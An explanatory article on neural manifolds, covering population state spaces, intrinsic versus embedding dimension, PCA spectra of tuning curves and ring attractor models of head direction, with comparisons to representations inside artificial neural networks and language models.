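# Neural manifolds in neuroscience and what they tell us about artificial neural networks

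## Population activity as points in a space

A neural manifold is the set of joint activity states that a population of neurons occupies. Neuroscientists picture it as a smooth curve or surface inside the much larger space of states the neurons could reach if each fired independently. The idea comes from systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons produce perception, memory and movement. Researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks have recently adopted it too.

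Classical neurophysiology studied one neuron at a time. Experimenters placed an electrode beside a cell, varied a stimulus or a movement, and plotted the cell's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it emits per second. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) gives two reasons why the field moved beyond this approach. Electrodes can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and many neurons beyond the early sensory areas respond to so many things that a plot of one cell explains little. The joint activity of a population is often easier to interpret than the activity of any single neuron in it.

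### From two neurons to many

Rodents and fruit flies have neurons whose firing depends on the compass direction in which the animal's head points. A tuning curve describes such a cell: it gives the neuron's mean firing rate as a function of a variable, here the heading. Suppose that cell A fires fastest when the animal faces north, that cell B fires fastest when it faces east, and that both tuning curves are sinusoidal. With θ for the heading, measured clockwise from north, the rates in spikes per second might be

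A = 20 + 15 cos θ

B = 20 + 15 sin θ

Plotting the two rates against each other, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, gives a point for each heading. North is at (35, 20), east at (20, 35), south at (5, 20) and west at (20, 5). As the animal turns through a full circle, the point moves around a circle of radius 15 centred on (20, 20). Cell A fires at 20 for both east and west, so its rate alone doesn't determine the heading, but the two rates together do. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) works through the same construction for two visual neurons and the orientation of an edge.

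The state space of N neurons has N axes, one per neuron, and a single point in it represents the activity of the whole population at one moment. As activity changes, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. Distances and angles in a space of 500 dimensions follow the same formulas as in the plane, even though nobody can draw such a space. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* describes how to turn a recording into points by counting each neuron's spikes in short time windows. T windows yield T points, which form a cloud in N dimensions. The cloud covers only the recorded neurons, and Westheimer (2026) warns in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically* that any conclusion from it holds only for that sample.

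Real neurons are seldom as simple as A and B. Suppose A also fires faster when the animal runs. A rate of 30 might then mean a northerly heading at rest or a more easterly one at a run. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity when a single neuron's rate depends on several variables at once, often through interactions between them rather than a simple sum. Mixed selectivity makes a single cell's rate ambiguous, but it need not make the population's activity ambiguous. If enough cells respond to heading and speed in different proportions, the states spread over a tube, where position around the tube gives the heading and position along it gives the speed.

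### Loop, plane and cluster

The circle that A and B trace has a geometry, which is its distances, angles and curvature, and a topology, which is the set of properties that survive any amount of stretching and bending. If cell B weakens, so that its rate swings by 7.5 spikes per second either side of 20 rather than by 15, the circle flattens into an ellipse. North and south stay 30 apart, but the distance between east and west falls from 30 to 15, so random variation in firing will more often make one look like the other. This changes the geometry but not the topology, because the ellipse is still one closed loop with no crossings.

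Some choices of cells do change the topology. If we replace B with a cell that prefers south, firing at a rate of 20 − 15 cos θ, the loop collapses to a line segment. The point moves back and forth along it as the animal turns, so east and west share a single point. If we instead replace B with a cell that prefers both north-east and south-west, firing at a rate of 20 + 15 sin 2θ, the path becomes a figure of eight that crosses itself, again at east and west. Adding B back as a third neuron separates these two headings, since B fires at 35 for east and at 5 for west. Kriegeskorte and Wei use a third neuron for the same purpose. A population can therefore form a simple loop even if some cells have odd tuning, provided it has enough cells of other kinds. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) makes this point about mice, where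 some head-direction cells have several peaks and the ring of population states twists through many dimensions but stays a ring.

A loop also differs from the flat space that contains it. If a hundred cells have sinusoidal tuning to heading θ, with preferred headings all round the compass, each cell's rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. All the population's states therefore lie exactly in a plane, which is a flat two-dimensional subspace of the hundred-dimensional state space. The states form a ring in that plane and leave most of it empty. For example, no heading puts the population at the ring's centre, where every cell would fire at its average rate. The ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the heading alone specifies a position on it, and an embedding dimension of two, because the smallest flat space that holds it is a plane. When the tuning curves are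 narrow bumps, the embedding dimension is much higher, but the intrinsic dimension is still one.

If an experimenter records only while the animal faces north, east, south or west, the points will form four clusters, each spread out by random variation in firing. A population that stored four separate categories could produce the same clusters. Only recordings at intermediate headings can distinguish the two cases, because in a ring the state passes continuously from one cluster to the next. Real recordings often have gaps like these. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes point-cloud manifolds, where the underlying surface is inferred from scattered samples.

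The standard tool for finding the flat space is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA first subtracts each neuron's mean rate. It then finds the direction in state space along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the firing rates, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Researchers keep the first few directions and drop the rest.

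If an animal spends equal time at every heading, PCA on the activity of cells A and B correctly finds two directions, each with half the variance. It would give the same result for a filled disc, so you can't tell from the output that the middle is empty. Later sections cover methods that can distinguish a ring from a disc.

### What counts as a neural manifold

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, just as a small piece of a circle looks like a straight line. A figure of eight is not a manifold because no neighbourhood of its crossing point resembles a line. Chung and Abbott acknowledge that most neural data are not manifolds in this strict sense either, since noise and sparse sampling leave no clean surface, but neuroscientists still use the word. They also use it in more than one way. In work on vision, an object manifold is the set of population responses to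 all the views of one object. This set can be an irregular cloud of points and need not vary smoothly with any one variable.

The neuroscientist Matthew Perich set three conditions for a neural manifold in an essay for a neuroscience magazine, The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*:

- Population activity keeps to a surface in state space.
- The surface is smooth and continuous, so that activity follows it over time.
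- The surface has fewer intrinsic dimensions than there are neurons.

The ring of head-direction states meets all of these conditions, but the four separate clumps do not because they are not continuous. The plane that PCA finds can also meet the conditions because it is smooth, and Perich grants that a flat subspace can technically be a manifold. He objects that a flat approximation may distort a curved original, and that reducing the number of dimensions does not by itself describe the surface's shape.

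These conditions are easy to meet. If we ignore noise, any sufficiently large population with smooth tuning to a handful of variables will satisfy them, whatever its wiring, because the variables are few. Bayones and colleagues require more before they call a structure a manifold. The geometry must recur across sessions, animals or separate halves of the data, it must have curvature or topology that a linear projection misses, and there must be evidence that it constrains what the population does. Otherwise they call it a "subspace". Their review also separates two origins for such a structure, which look the same in a plot of the states. A population may inherit a ring from the variable it encodes, as any set of cells with suitable tuning to heading will, or the circuit's own connections may hold activity on the ring even without input, as in the attractor networks of later sections.

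Researchers also disagree about which states belong to the manifold. Langdon and colleagues count the states that activity explores. Perich and Narain (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, count the states that are possible given the constraints on the circuit, which can be internal, such as its connections, or external, such as the animal's behaviour. If an animal only ever looked between north and east, the explored states would form a quarter of the loop. Whether the other three quarters are "possible" depends on whether the animal's habits count as a constraint. The difference matters because a claim about possible states is a prediction about activity nobody has yet recorded, and an experiment can refute it.

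Much of the literature uses the term "manifold" more loosely than this. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* follows a typical procedure. It applies PCA to smoothed firing rates from monkeys' motor cortex for each task, keeps the leading 12 components, and calls the result that task's neural manifold. The 12 components covered at least 60% of the variance in every task and monkey, and the findings held with 8 or 15. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* uses "lower-dimensional subspace" and "neural manifold" as synonyms. Such results can be sound as results about subspaces, but they give no evidence that the activity lies on a ring or a curved sheet, or that anything forces it to stay in the subspace where it was found.

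### Units, layers and features

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a number, its activation. The activations of N units at one moment again make a point in a space with N axes, so the definition of a state space carries over word for word. In a feedforward network activity runs once from input to output through successive layers. In a recurrent network the units also feed back on one another, so that each state depends on the one before:

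hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here hₜ is the vector of activations at step t, xₜ is the input, W and U are tables of connection weights, and f is the nonlinear function. The activity of a recurrent network follows a trajectory in the same sense as that of a brain circuit, and it can keep moving or stay in place after the input stops.

Large language models use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector with key vectors from that token and those before it, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the stream. The transformer is feedforward within a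 single pass through its layers, because nothing loops back.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what such networks compute internally, has mostly assumed that the residual stream has a simple layout. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the assumption's current popularity to a 2022 paper in which Elhage and colleagues claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input that the network tracks. If "female" is a direction, adding the same vector should move "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman". A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict the feature, should also be able to detect it.

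How well this works depends on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms the experimenters had not thought of at first. Similarly, a neuron's tuning curve can look flat because the experimenter plotted its firing rate against the wrong variable.

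A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents features as directions that are only nearly orthogonal, which causes some interference. Three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but a probe for one of them then picks up −0.5 whenever another is active at strength 1. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, and they do little harm as long as few features are active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if a linear probe has to recover each of them. The proof does not show that trained models store that many. Under superposition, a single unit takes part in many features, much as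 a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to many variables.

Researchers separate superposed features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. A penalty during training keeps most of these directions inactive for any given input. Each direction is a candidate feature. Lee and colleagues cite one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model's output shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

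### Why interpretability researchers cite neuroscience

A heading would not fit on a single linear direction, because headings form a circle. Language models also have circular variables. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles. They treat these as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a linear direction. The findings don't contradict the weak form, that some features are linear directions, but Lee and colleagues note that almost nothing could refute it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also refers to growing evidence for features with shapes more complex than a single direction.

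Neuroscientists had been describing curved codes for continuous variables for years before researchers applied the idea to artificial networks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text and found a curve covered by ten features with overlapping ranges. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and call the parallel suggestive but imperfect. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated the analysis and also found a helix-like curve. Chung and Abbott think artificial networks can help neuroscience in turn, because both fields have to interpret high-dimensional activity and artificial networks are a convenient place to test methods meant for brains.

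A ring of states in a mouse and a ring of weekdays in a language model have the same topology, but that alone reveals little about how either system produces or uses its ring. Which findings and methods from the study of neural manifolds also apply to artificial networks, both recurrent networks and transformers? And where does the comparison fail, either because the systems compute differently or because a kind of evidence exists for only one of them?

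## Intrinsic and embedding dimension

A head-direction ring has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of at least two. Reports that neural activity is "low-dimensional" often don't specify which dimension is low, and the two can differ by a factor of thousands.

The intrinsic dimension of a neural manifold is the number of continuous variables needed to locate a state on it, and the embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes both from the ambient dimension, which is the number of recorded neurons and doesn't describe the structure of their activity. For noisy recordings, researchers usually estimate the embedding dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain a chosen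 share of the variance, often 80%.

A bowl-shaped surface in the state space of three neurons extends along all three axes, but two coordinates locate any point on it. Perich uses this example in The Transmitter to argue that a manifold with few intrinsic dimensions may still extend into every dimension of state space. "Low-dimensional" can therefore mean that a few variables describe the activity or that a few principal components account for most of its variance, and the first doesn't imply the second.

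Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a population encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them. For example, encoding two variables in orthogonal subspaces would let downstream neurons read one without interference from the other. They concede that direct evidence for such orthogonal readouts in the brain is lacking.

### The participation ratio

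The choice between 80% and 95% is a convention, so many studies report the participation ratio (PR) instead. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

When k components have equal variance and the rest have none, PR equals k. Unequal variances lower it. The circle that cells A and B traced in the previous section has a PR of 2. When cell B weakened and the circle flattened into an ellipse, the ratio of the variances became 4 to 1. This gives a PR of 25/17, or about 1.5, even though the ellipse still spans two dimensions.

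The participation ratio measures embedding dimension, with each direction weighted by its variance. It can fall below the intrinsic dimension. For example, a flat sheet ten times as long as it is wide has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but its variances along the two axes are in the ratio 100 to 1, so its participation ratio is 1.02.

### One ring, many components

Suppose N cells have identical, symmetric tuning curves, with preferred headings φ₁ to φ_N spaced evenly around the circle, and the animal spends equal time at every heading. When the animal's heading is θ, cell j fires at a rate f(θ − φⱼ). The covariance between two cells depends only on the angle between their preferred headings, so each row of the covariance matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine patterns across the cells, whatever the shape of the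 tuning curve.

The shape does set the eigenvalues. Any smooth tuning curve of this kind is a sum of waves, its Fourier series:

f(θ) = a₀ + a₁ cos θ + a₂ cos 2θ + a₃ cos 3θ + …

For cell j, the nth wave is

aₙ cos n(θ − φⱼ) = aₙ cos nθ cos nφⱼ + aₙ sin nθ sin nφⱼ

The factors cos nφⱼ and sin nφⱼ describe two fixed patterns across the population. The patterns are orthogonal and equal in length, and the heading changes only how strongly each is present. If there are enough cells to resolve the wave, the variance along each pattern is N aₙ²/4. The PCA variances therefore come in equal pairs and are proportional to the squared Fourier coefficients of the tuning curve. In the plane of the nth pair, the state goes round a circle n times for each full turn of the head.

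The von Mises function, f(θ) = exp(κ cos θ), is a standard bell-shaped curve for angles that narrows as the concentration κ increases. Its Fourier coefficients are proportional to the modified Bessel functions Iₙ(κ). For κ = 1, the squares of I₁, I₂ and I₃ are 0.3194, 0.0184 and 0.0005, and the first pair accounts for 94.4% of the variance. For κ = 10, I₁ to I₅ are roughly 2,671, 2,282, 1,758, 1,226 and 777, so the squares fall much more slowly.

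| | κ = 1 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full width of tuning curve at half its peak | 144° | 43° |
| Variance in first 2 components | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| Variance in first 4 components | 99.9% | 69.3% |
| Variance in first 8 components | over 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Components needed for 80% | 2 | 6 |
| Components needed for 95% | 3 | 8 |
| Participation ratio | 2.24 | 7.04 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 |

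Both rings remain one-dimensional. A researcher who plots the first two components of the narrowly tuned population will see a perfect circle and may take it for the whole structure. The plot leaves out 60% of the variance, and all of that variance also depends on heading. (The character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in a language model has similar ripples through extra dimensions.)

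De and Chaudhuri prove that this holds generally in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*. For Gaussian tuning curves whose standard deviation is a fraction σ of the circle, they find that capturing 95% of the variance takes about 1.96/(√2 πσ) components, so halving the tuning width doubles the count. The κ = 10 curve is close to a Gaussian with σ = 0.05, for which the formula gives 8.8, which rounds up to nine. One of the nine is the mean activity, which they include and ordinary PCA removes. The remaining eight match the number in the table.

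The number of components grows exponentially with the number of variables. If Gaussian tuning curves tile a space of eight variables, capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 components, even with broad tuning. De and Chaudhuri also prove exponential growth for neurons whose response is a product of separate factors, as when attention scales the response to a stimulus, so the growth doesn't depend on each neuron responding to only a few stimuli. A smooth manifold with D intrinsic dimensions can generically fit into 2D + 1 dimensions, so topology doesn't require this many.

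These proofs assume that the cells' preferred values cover the combinations of all the variables and that the animal encounters those combinations. A recording from a few hundred neurons cannot show 600,000 components. For broadly tuned, low-dimensional systems such as head direction, De and Chaudhuri expect only a modest overcount.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension avoid the overcount by using small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. On a D-dimensional manifold, the number of data points within a small distance r of a point grows as r to the power D. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, tested several estimators on a 256-unit recurrent network trained to respond in the direction of a stimulus. The network's states lay on a cone, with time along the axis and response angle around it, so their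 intrinsic dimension was two. A linear method gave seven. Their own local estimator gave 2.35, but a popular nearest-neighbour method gave 7.03 because it measured mostly noise at the smallest distances. Local methods can therefore still overcount. A later section covers methods that also fit coordinates to the curved surface.

### How the task caps the count

Laboratory recordings usually show few dimensions, even though common codes produce many. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, attribute the low counts to the tasks. They prove an upper bound, which they call neuronal task complexity, on the embedding dimension of the averaged activity. To compute it, they divide each task parameter's range by the distance along that parameter over which the population's activity stays correlated with itself. The bound is the product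 of these ratios, up to a constant factor.

Suppose a monkey reaches in all directions, each reach lasts 600 milliseconds, and activity stays correlated over about 90 degrees of direction and 150 milliseconds of time. Ignoring the constant, the task complexity is (360/90) × (600/150) = 16, so recording from a thousand neurons instead of a hundred would not raise the dimension above 16. Gao and Ganguli report that a small task complexity explains the low dimension of recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. *How the brain might work* (2017) concludes that low-dimensional signals in the brain "may be an artifact of overly simple tasks".

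The bound depends on the brain as well as the task, because narrower tuning shortens the distance over which activity stays correlated. The two rings in the table come from the same task, an animal turning through a full circle, but differ threefold in participation ratio. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli also attributes dimensionality to both the complexity of the task and the way the brain encodes it. A measured dimension close to the bound is therefore weak evidence that the circuit's wiring restricts activity, and one far below it would be better evidence. De and Chaudhuri suggest another test. The bound often grows exponentially with the number of task parameters, so if the task limits dimension, the measured dimension should climb steeply as experimenters add parameters.

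### Thousands of images

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) used a much richer set of stimuli in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of awake mice, using a microscope that detects the calcium signals accompanying spikes. They showed the mice 2,800 natural images twice each, for half a second at a time, and counted only the variance that recurred across both showings, which excluded most of the noise.

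The variance of the nth principal component fell off as 1/n. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the 1/n decay persisted when the researchers removed that spectrum from the stimuli. Because a 1/n spectrum has a very long tail, the embedding dimension depends heavily on the measure. If the decay held exactly over 2,800 components, the participation ratio would be 44, but capturing 80% of the variance would take about 510 components.

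Stringer and colleagues also proved that a population code cannot be smooth if its spectrum decays too slowly. On the ring, a slight change in heading moves the state by a squared distance proportional to a₁² + 4a₂² + 9a₃² + …, because the nth wave changes n times as fast as the first. If the variances aₙ² follow a power law, this sum is finite only when they fall faster than 1/n³. Otherwise, a tiny turn of the head could produce a change in activity that is arbitrarily large relative to the turn. With d variables instead of one, there are more waves at each frequency, and the critical exponent drops from 3 to 1 + 2/d. Natural images vary in so many ways that this limit is close to 1, and the measured exponent was also close to 1. The theory predicts steeper spectra for simpler sets of stimuli, and the recordings confirmed this.

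The exact 1/n law is now in dispute. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, developed new estimators for recordings with more neurons than trials and applied them to mouse visual cortex. They found that two exponents describe the spectrum better than one, and that the later components decay faster than Stringer and colleagues had thought, which would mean the representation has substantially fewer dimensions. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near one in monkeys too, but its 166 neurons are too few to determine how the later components decay.

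Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the original mice to estimate the intrinsic dimension, which the spectrum does not give. They estimated about 150 for the 2,800 images and about 15 for a set of 32. The averaged responses to 32 images are only 32 points, which can span at most 31 dimensions, so an experiment with only the small set would have missed most of the structure. This result supports Gao and Ganguli's objection and is compatible with a faster-decaying tail, but it comes from a single animal.

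These experiments enriched the stimuli more than the behaviour. A richer task can raise the cap on dimension, but even in freer behaviour the intrinsic dimension can stay low if the population encodes only a few variables. The twisted head-direction ring in mice is one example. The circuit tracks a single angle, and Jazayeri and Ostojic note that the recordings come from foraging animals. They also describe a study of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex during navigation that found about three intrinsic dimensions, two of which matched the animal's position, and again many more embedding dimensions.

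### Resolution against robustness

Narrow tuning gives a population finer resolution but spreads its activity across more dimensions. Suppose the κ = 1 and κ = 10 populations have the same total variance and the same amount of noise in every direction. The points for two headings one degree apart are then 2.25 times as far from each other on the narrowly tuned ring, so noise is less likely to make one heading look like the other.

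Narrow tuning loses this advantage at larger angles. On the narrowly tuned ring, two headings are about 1.56 ring radii apart whether they differ by 90 degrees or 180, because the groups of active cells hardly overlap at either angle. On the broadly tuned ring, the distance keeps growing, from 1.45 radii at 90 degrees to 1.94 at 180. With broad tuning, large errors are therefore less likely, and distance in state space still reflects how different two headings are.

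Tuning width also affects what downstream neurons can learn. A neuron that takes a weighted sum of narrowly tuned cells can easily respond to one small range of headings. With broad tuning, almost all the variance lies in the first two components, so the neuron needs large weights to respond as sharply, and these also amplify noise. But what it learns about one heading carries over to a wider range of nearby headings. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a general form of this trade-off, in which high-dimensional embeddings make it easier to extract variables without interference, but too many dimensions harm generalisation.

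It is less clear how high-dimensional the brain's code can be. Stringer and colleagues argue that smoothness sets the limit, because small changes in the input would dominate the response if the code were not smooth. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) dispute this in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*. Using Fisher information, which measures how precisely noisy responses determine the stimulus, they proved that large populations remain robust even when the code is not smooth. In their model, the 1/n spectrum is the best compromise between precision and energy use. Both explanations were built to account for a single power law. If Pospisil and Pillow are right that the tail decays faster, the dimension of the code in mouse visual cortex is below the limit that either explanation predicts.

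## How a ring attractor holds and updates an angle

Head-direction cells keep signalling a heading in the dark and update it when the animal turns. Estimates of dimension can't explain this, because they describe which states a population occupies, not what keeps it there. The standard explanation is a ring attractor, a recurrent network whose own connections hold its activity on a closed loop of stable states.

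Skaggs and colleagues (1995), in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, proposed an attractor network that takes input from vision and from the vestibular system, the inner ear's motion sensors. Zhang (1996), in *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics*, analysed how such a network could update its heading from self-motion and calibrate it against familiar landmarks. Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky (1995), in *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex*, arrived at much the same mathematics while studying how visual neurons respond to the orientation of an edge. Their network can be solved by hand, and Hansel and Sompolinsky (1998) give a full solution in *Modeling Feature Selectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*. The model's angles repeat every 180 degrees because an edge looks the same after half a turn, so the equations below rescale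 them to a full circle.

### The equations

Take N cells with preferred headings θ₁ to θ_N, evenly spaced around the circle. Cell i fires at rate rᵢ and receives a constant input I as well as input from the other cells:

τ drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + [I + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ]₊

Wᵢⱼ = (J₀ + J₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)) / N

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so a cell is silent below a threshold and responds linearly above it. The time constant τ sets how fast a cell's rate follows its input. The original papers use a few milliseconds, and the examples here use 10 milliseconds to keep the numbers round.

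J₀ sets the part of the connection weight that is the same for every pair of cells, and J₁ sets how strongly the weight depends on the similarity of their preferred headings. With J₀ = −2 and J₁ = 4, two cells with the same preferred heading excite each other with weight 2/N, and two cells with opposite headings inhibit each other with weight −6/N. Most real neurons either excite or inhibit other cells, so a single population that does both is a simplification. Hansel and Sompolinsky show that under some conditions this single population behaves exactly like separate excitatory and inhibitory populations.

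### From uniform firing to a bump

The cells can all fire at the same rate, I/(1 − J₀). With I = 20 spikes per second and J₀ = −2, that rate is 6.7. Now suppose that chance adds a small ripple, ε cos(θ − ψ), which raises the rates of cells near some heading ψ and lowers those on the far side. The connections feed the ripple back multiplied by J₁/2, where the half is the average of cos² around the circle. The −rᵢ term meanwhile removes it, so

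τ dε/dt = (J₁/2 − 1) ε

If J₁ is below 2, the ripple fades and the network returns to uniform firing. Above 2 it grows, until the cells on the far side fall silent and drop out of the feedback. What remains is a single bump of activity:

r(θ) = A [cos(θ − ψ) − cos w]₊

Here ψ is the heading at the peak, w is the half-width and A sets the height. To sustain itself, the bump must produce feedback with the same amplitude A. The feedback amplitude is J₁ times the average of r(θ) cos(θ − ψ) over all cells, and integrating from −w to w gives the condition

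J₁ (w − ½ sin 2w) = 2π

with w in radians. For J₁ = 4 the solution is w = π/2, or 90 degrees, because sin 2w is then zero. Half the cells are active. Stronger modulation gives a narrower bump:

| J₁ | Half-width w | Share of cells active |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 100% |
| 2.49 | 120° | 67% |
| 4 | 90° | 50% |
| 10.2 | 60° | 33% |
| 22.0 | 45° | 25% |

The input I does not appear in the condition, so it affects only the height. At J₁ = 4 the height is πI/|J₀|, which is 31.4 spikes per second for the values above, and doubling I doubles it. J₀ must be negative here, because without inhibition nothing would stop the activity from growing. Ben-Yishai and colleagues used the fixed width to explain why the tuning of visual neurons changes so little with image contrast.

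Since all the cells are alike, the bump's profile across cells has the same shape as each cell's tuning curve across headings. For J₁ = 4, this shape is the positive half of a cosine wave, and the first two principal components capture 84% of the variance in the ring's activity.

### Why the bump can rest anywhere

The equations don't favour any particular ψ. The weights depend only on differences between headings, so rotating the whole pattern of activity gives each cell the same activity and input that another cell had before. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, prove that in a continuous ring with uniform input, any rotated copy of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium.

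A small shift of the bump neither grows nor shrinks. It changes the rates of the active cells by a pattern proportional to sin(θ − ψ), and the connections return this pattern multiplied by J₁(w − ½ sin 2w)/2π. The condition for the width makes that factor exactly one, so the feedback replaces what decays. In linear stability analysis, an eigenvalue is the rate at which a small disturbance grows, so the eigenvalue for a shift is zero.

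Other disturbances die out. In the worked example, Hansel and Sompolinsky's stability equations give eigenvalues of −0.56/τ and −1.44/τ for changes to the bump's height and width, so the slower one fades with a time constant of about 18 milliseconds. Patterns that the connections don't feed back at all decay at a rate of 1/τ.

Theorists call this combination marginal stability, and a set of states that has it is a continuous attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a manifold of fixed points, with attraction towards the manifold and neither attraction nor repulsion along it. An off-manifold perturbation, such as briefly silencing a few active cells, distorts the bump. The bump then regains its shape, but it may settle at a slightly different heading, and the network has no record of the old one. An on-manifold perturbation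 changes the stored angle without distorting the bump.

The ring holds a single bump only for some choices of weights. Wang and Zhang find equilibria with two bumps on opposite sides of the ring when the weights also include a cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ) term. If the two bumps moved around the ring at half the speed of the head's rotation, each cell would still have an ordinary tuning curve with one peak, so recordings from one cell at a time could not rule out two bumps.

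### Turning with the head

To follow the animal's movements, the network has to shift the bump at a speed proportional to the head's angular velocity. Zhang's model does this by adding an asymmetric component to the weights, so that each cell excites its neighbours more on one side than on the other. Real synapses could not easily change their weights with every turn, but two extra populations of cells with fixed connections can achieve the same effect. Barry and Burgess (2014), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, call these shifter cells.

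Each extra population is a ring that receives a copy of the bump. Cells in the clockwise ring project back to the main ring with their connections displaced clockwise by an angle δ, and cells in the counterclockwise ring project back with the opposite displacement. When the head is still, both rings are equally active and their pushes cancel. A clockwise turn raises the output of the clockwise ring by a factor 1 + g and lowers that of the other to 1 − g. With Δ for θᵢ − θⱼ and headings measured clockwise, the combined projection is

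(1 + g) cos(Δ − δ) + (1 − g) cos(Δ + δ) = 2 cos δ cos Δ + 2g sin δ sin Δ

The first term on the right has the same shape as the existing weights and counts towards J₁. The second excites cells ahead of the bump and inhibits cells behind it. If the overall strength of this sine term is v, and the extra rings respond linearly and quickly, the bump moves at

dψ/dt = v / (J₁τ)

For J₁ = 4 and τ = 10 milliseconds, a turn of 90 degrees per second needs v = 0.063, under 2% of J₁. The bump's position is then the running total of all the turns so far, so the network integrates angular velocity. It also integrates errors, so if v is 5% too large, a full turn of the head moves the bump 378 degrees instead of 360.

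### Correction by landmarks

A familiar landmark can remove such errors if it supplies extra input to the cells for the correct heading. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, classify this as an external force on the attractor, because it biases the activity without changing the recurrent connections. Suppose the landmark adds an input B cos(θ − θ_L), where θ_L is the correct heading and B is small. To a first approximation the bump then moves at

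dψ/dt = (B / Aτ) sin(θ_L − ψ)

With A = 31.4 and B = 1, a small error shrinks with a time constant of about 0.3 seconds. The correction is fastest when the error is 90 degrees and falls to zero at exactly 180 degrees, where the bump stays in place until noise moves it to one side.

During the correction, the bump passes through the intermediate headings. Ben-Yishai and colleagues called this virtual rotation and proposed using it to test whether the tuning comes mainly from the input. If it does, the old bump fades in place while a new one grows at the new angle, and the cells between them stay silent.

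Ben-Yishai, Hansel and Sompolinsky (1997), in *Traveling Waves and the Processing of Weakly Tuned Inputs*, found that the bump follows a slowly rotating input with a constant lag but can't keep up above a critical speed. For the landmark in the example, that speed is about 180 degrees per second.

The network also has to learn which heading goes with which landmark. Barry and Burgess describe a proposal based on Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between cells that are active together. While the bump is still accurate, visual cells that respond to the landmark strengthen their connections to the head-direction cells active at that moment. Later, the sight of the landmark reactivates those head-direction cells.

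### Drift from noise

Marginal stability lets a ring hold any angle, but it also means that nothing pushes the bump back when noise moves it along the manifold. Random variation in firing shifts the bump in either direction, and these shifts add up as a random walk, so the variance of the error grows in proportion to time. If the standard deviation is 5 degrees after 10 seconds, it will be 10 degrees after 40.

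In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), Noorman, Hulse and colleagues simulated rings with random noise and no velocity input. After about 10 seconds, the variance grew linearly with time, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of neurons for a fixed J₁. Four times as many neurons would therefore halve the standard deviation.

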